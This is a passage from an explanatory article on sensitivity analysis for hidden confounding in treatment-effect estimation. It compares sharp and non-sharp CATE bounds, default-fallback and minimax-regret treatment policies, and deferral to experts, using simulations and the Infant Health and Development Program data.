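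Sharp bounds support stronger conclusions. Oprescu and colleagues applied the B-Learner to survey data on 9,915 Americans to study whether eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan increases wealth. Earlier analyses that assumed no hidden confounding had found a strong increase. At a Γ of about 1.8, the intervals for about half of the people included a reduction in wealth. Because the bounds are sharp, hidden confounding of that strength could account for these people's apparent gains, apart from estimation error.

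### Other models and other treatments

Steve Yadlowsky and his co-authors, who bounded the CATE under Rosenbaum's model, obtained sharp bounds for each average potential outcome. To show that their bounds on the effect are also sharp, they needed an additional assumption about the symmetry of the outcomes, because under Rosenbaum's model the extreme values of the two averages cannot always occur in the same population.

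Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, combine Tan's model with an instrument, which is something that influences who gets the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, such as random assignment in a trial where some participants don't follow their assignment. The average outcome if everyone took the treatment must be the same in both assigned groups, which rules out some effects. In their invented example with Γ = 1.6, the instrument narrows the range for the population's average effect from [−0.047, 0.321] to [0.131, 0.293]. With the instrument, no Γ below 1.375 is compatible with the example's data. Their bounds are for population averages, not for the CATE.

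Treatments that vary in dose need a different approach, because few people in a dataset get exactly the same dose. Several groups have adapted Tan's model to doses. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, derives sharp bounds on the CATE between two doses. The analyst replaces Γ with limits on how quickly the expected outcome and the likelihood of receiving a dose can change as the dose changes.

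## When to treat, fall back or hedge

A doctor who knew the CATE would treat patients with record x if it was negative and leave them untreated if it was positive. An interval that includes zero gives no such answer. Kallus and colleagues propose the following rule:

- If the whole interval is at or below zero, treat.
- If the whole interval is at or above zero, do not treat.
- Otherwise, follow the default policy.

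The default policy is the decision the doctor would make without the observational data. For example, if clinical trials have not produced enough evidence to approve a drug, the default may be not to prescribe it.

### Why the rule keeps to the default

Let π(x) be the share of people with record x who get the treatment under some policy, and π₀(x) the share who get it under the default. Treatment adds τ(x) to the average loss of those who receive it, so switching from the default to the new policy changes the average loss by

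regret against the default = average of ( π(X) − π₀(X) ) × τ(X)

Since the true τ is unknown, Kallus and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against the default, where τ takes the least favorable value in the interval at every x. Negative regret means the policy improves on the default. The worst value at one x does not depend on the value at another, so the problem can be solved for each x separately.

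If the default is not to treat, treating everyone with record x adds τ(x) to their average loss. At worst, τ(x) is the upper end of the interval, so treatment is worthwhile only if the upper end is zero or less. If the default is to treat, withholding treatment adds −τ(x), which is at worst the lower end with its sign reversed, so withholding is worthwhile only if the lower end is zero or more.

Treating only some of the group doesn't help. If the interval's upper end is +0.015, treating half the group could still add 0.0075 to the average loss, while the default adds nothing. Kallus and colleagues' more general proof covers such fractional policies and leads to the same rule.

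In practice, analysts have only an estimate of the interval. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, the estimated rule's worst-case regret against the default converges to the lowest achievable value as the sample grows (Theorem 2). The estimated rule makes mistakes only where an estimated end of the interval has the wrong sign. In a large sample, this happens mainly where the true end is close to zero, so the mistake adds little regret.

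However, the "lowest achievable value" is defined relative to the paper's own interval, which is generally too wide. In the worked example, with Γ = 1.5 and a default of no treatment, the paper's interval is [−0.345, +0.015], so nobody gets the treatment. The sharp interval is [−0.308, −0.025], so everyone should get it. The 2019 rule is therefore not optimal under Tan's model.

This error always favors the default, because widening an interval can only change the decision by making the interval include zero. Oprescu and colleagues warn that bounds that are valid but not sharp can lead to overly cautious decisions, but when the default is to treat, too much caution means treating too many people.

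### Regret against what?

The same interval can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the default. The interval [−0.345, +0.015] includes zero, so everybody gets the treatment if the default is to treat, and nobody gets it if the default is not to treat. In the hormone study, the interval at Γ = 1.22 included zero for nearly all women, so the rule would withhold the therapy from them only if withholding it was already the default.

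Current practice is not always a suitable default. If doctors prescribe a drug because earlier observational studies favored it, using that practice as the default may bring the same confounding back into the decision.

An alternative is to measure regret against the choice the doctor would make if they knew the true effect. The economist Charles Manski studied minimax-regret decisions in his 2005 lectures *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*. Under this criterion, treating only a fraction of a group can be best.

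Suppose the treatment could lower the average loss by as much as B or raise it by as much as H, and a share p of the group gets it. If the treatment helps, the untreated share misses a benefit of up to (1 − p) × B. If it harms, the treated share suffers a harm of up to p × H. Treating more people reduces the first risk and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

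p = B / (B + H)

For the interval [−0.345, +0.015], this gives 0.345/0.360, or about 96 percent.

A decision-maker could also ignore regret and minimize the worst possible event rate. Treating everyone does this in the worked example. The table compares the three options in events per hundred people.

| Who gets the treatment | Worst-case regret against a default of no treatment | Worst-case regret against the best possible choice | Worst possible event rate |
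|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| About 96 percent | 1.48 | 1.48 | 37.6 |
| Everyone | 1.55 | 1.55 | 36.8 |

Each column has a different winner, although all three use the same data and the same Γ.

The main argument for using the default as the reference is that, if Γ is large enough and the sample is large, using the observational data will not make the average outcome worse than ignoring them. This guarantee suits a regulator who must answer for harm caused by a new treatment. The default may also reflect trials or experience that the interval leaves out.

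But the guarantee doesn't account for missed benefits. In the example, following the rule means giving up a possible reduction of 34.5 events per hundred to avoid a possible increase of 1.5. The decision also switches abruptly from treating everyone to treating nobody as Γ rises past 1.45. When the reference is the best possible choice, the share treated falls gradually, to 96 percent at Γ = 1.5 and 76 percent at Γ = 2.

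Regret against the best possible choice counts missed benefits and harms equally and requires no default. However, the resulting recommendation depends on how far the interval extends on each side of zero, which in turn depends on Γ, a value the analyst may have little basis for choosing. Using this criterion can also mean treating only some of the people with identical records, which patients may find hard to accept.

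Splitting the group gains little in the worked example, where treating 96 percent instead of everyone reduces the worst-case regret only from 1.55 to 1.48. It matters more when the possible harm and benefit are closer in size. At Γ = 1.5, Tan's results for right heart catheterization allowed anything from 5.4 fewer to 16.2 more deaths per hundred patients. If a hospital had to set one policy for all of these patients, its worst-case regret against the best possible choice would be 16.2 if it catheterized everyone, 5.4 if it catheterized nobody and about 4.1 if it catheterized a quarter. If it chose that quarter at random, it would also be running a trial, which could settle whether catheterization raises or lowers deaths.

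Unlike falling back on a default or splitting a group, deferring to an expert can add information. A doctor at the bedside may be able to see a hidden confounder, such as how sick the patient looks. Deferral is therefore most useful when the expert knows something the records omit.

### How the rule performed in simulations

Kallus and colleagues tested the rule on the simulated population described earlier, with its hidden yes-or-no factor. They set the default to never treating and repeated each simulation 20 times. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) with samples of 1,000 people. The ideal rule uses the true effects, which no analyst would know.

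| True Γ | Rule with Γ = 1.6 | Rule with Γ = 2.7 | Rule with Γ = 4.5 | Ignoring hidden confounding | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −1.65 | −1.64 | −1.63 | −1.60 | −1.68 |
| 2.7 | −1.58 | −1.64 | −1.64 | −1.48 | −1.68 |
| 4.5 | −1.51 | −1.60 | −1.63 | −1.36 | −1.68 |

When confounding was strongest, a rule that ignored it did 0.32 worse than the ideal rule, while the interval rule with the correct Γ did only 0.05 worse. With 5,000 people and the correct Γ, the interval rule came within 0.01 of the ideal at every level of confounding.

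Setting Γ too low did more harm than setting it too high. When the true value was 4.5, an analyst who used 1.6 got a result of −1.51, a little over half of the improvement available from the correct value. Setting Γ too high never worsened the result by more than 0.02 with 1,000 people, or 0.05 with 5,000.

The design favors the rule partly because the hidden factor affects treatment as strongly as the true Γ allows. Real confounding may be much weaker than that, and a rule built for the worst case would then give up more benefit for less protection.

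Second, the hidden factor in this simulation makes the treatment look better than it is. With a default of never treating, the rule can improve on the ordinary estimate only by withholding treatment that the estimate would recommend, which is the right correction here. If hidden confounding instead made a useful treatment look harmful, an analyst who ignored it would treat too few people, and this default would not fix that. Likewise, setting Γ too high does little harm only if the default is reasonably good.

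### Deferring when the data are scarce

The rule uses the estimated ends of the interval as if they were exact. But if the event rates in the worked example come from only 100 treated and 100 untreated people, the sharp upper end of −0.025 has a standard error of about 0.07. Adding two standard errors would move the upper end to about +0.11, so a cautious doctor would return to the default.

Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) also account for scarce data in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*. They distinguish three reasons for not knowing how someone would respond to treatment: the data contain few similar people, similar people nearly all got the same treatment, or the records omit a confounder. Kallus, Mao and Zhou's 2019 interval is designed for the third. Where there are no data, its bounds can become meaningless without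 warning to the analyst.

Their method trains several neural networks on the same data. Each network estimates the nominal propensity and the distribution of outcomes, and the analyst uses each network's estimates to calculate an interval for a given Γ. The estimates tend to vary more between networks for people who resemble few others in the data. The final interval runs from the average lower end minus two standard deviations to the average upper end plus two standard deviations, so it widens where the networks' results differ.

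Jesson and colleagues prove that their bounds, before this widening, converge to tight limits. But those are the limits in Definition 2 of the 2019 paper, so they are also generally too wide.

On the simulated population above, the two methods performed similarly. The neural networks had a lower average error in five of the nine combinations of true and assumed Γ, including all three in which the assumed value was too high. The 2019 method did better in the other four, including all three in which the assumed value was too low. We would expect this pattern if the 2019 method's extra width makes it more cautious.

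The neural networks had a clearer advantage with complicated records. Jesson and colleagues replaced the single recorded characteristic with images of handwritten digits, so methods had to infer the characteristic from the image. With the correct Γ, their rule scored between −1.38 and −1.40, compared with −1.41 for the ideal rule. The 2019 method could not handle the full set of images and gave no sensible results on a smaller set.

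#### The infant-health test

Jesson and colleagues also tested whether intervals can identify the cases that a doctor should refer to an expert. They used records from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial that offered child care and home visits to premature infants with low birth weights. Jennifer Hill had earlier removed a non-random part of the treated group to imitate an observational study, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children. She also replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones, so the better choice for each child was known.

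Jesson and colleagues created hidden confounding by withholding one of the 25 recorded characteristics from the methods, namely whether the mother was married when the child was born. Her marital status was related to treatment and still affected the simulated outcomes. They generated 200 versions of the data, each with 470 children for training and 75 for testing.

For each test child, they found the smallest Γ at which the interval included zero. A low value means even weak confounding could reverse the recommendation, so they deferred those children first. They then measured how often the recommendations for the remaining children were wrong. This approach avoids choosing a single Γ, but someone still has to decide what share of cases to defer.

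The error rates appear only as curves. Deferring the children about whom the networks disagreed most reduced errors moderately, as did deferring those whose recommendations were most sensitive to hidden confounding. Combining the two criteria worked best. The 2019 method performed poorly, probably because the 24 characteristics in the records were too many for its kernels.

Oprescu and colleagues repeated the test with 400 versions of the data and added their B-Learner, which estimates sharp bounds. Jesson and colleagues' method and the B-Learner with neural networks performed best, with nearly equal results. The B-Learner with random forests also beat the 2019 method.

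The near-tie suggests that sharper bounds made little difference on these data and that handling many characteristics well mattered more. It is weaker evidence about the allowance for scarce data, because Oprescu and colleagues trained only one network for each method, instead of several, to save computation.

Neither test includes an actual expert. The error rate covers only the children who were not deferred, so a method can achieve a low error rate by deferring the hard cases, even if the expert would do no better with them. The error rate also counts every wrong recommendation equally, whether the child would lose a lot or almost nothing. A hospital would need to know how well its doctors decide the deferred cases before it could tell whether deferral improves outcomes overall.

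### Learning a policy directly

Another approach is to skip the interval and search directly for a good policy. Kallus and Zhou's *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) uses a sensitivity model similar to Tan's to look for policies of a chosen form that hold up under hidden confounding.

Searching directly over policies can help when the policy has to be simple. Suppose a hospital wants a single age above which it stops offering a treatment. An analyst could fit a straight line to the effect at each age and set the cut-off where the line crosses zero. But the line also has to fit very young and very old patients, which can move the crossing point to the wrong age. Searching over cut-offs avoids this problem because it compares the policies themselves.

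The disadvantage, as Kallus and colleagues point out, is that the result is only a policy, with no estimate of how large the effect might be or how uncertain it is. A doctor may want both when comparing the recommendation with other medical knowledge. The partial CATE is a compromise. Kallus and colleagues prove that a rule based on its intervals has the same large-sample guarantee against the default as the original rule. With intervals by age, the policy depends only on age, but it need not have a single cut-off.
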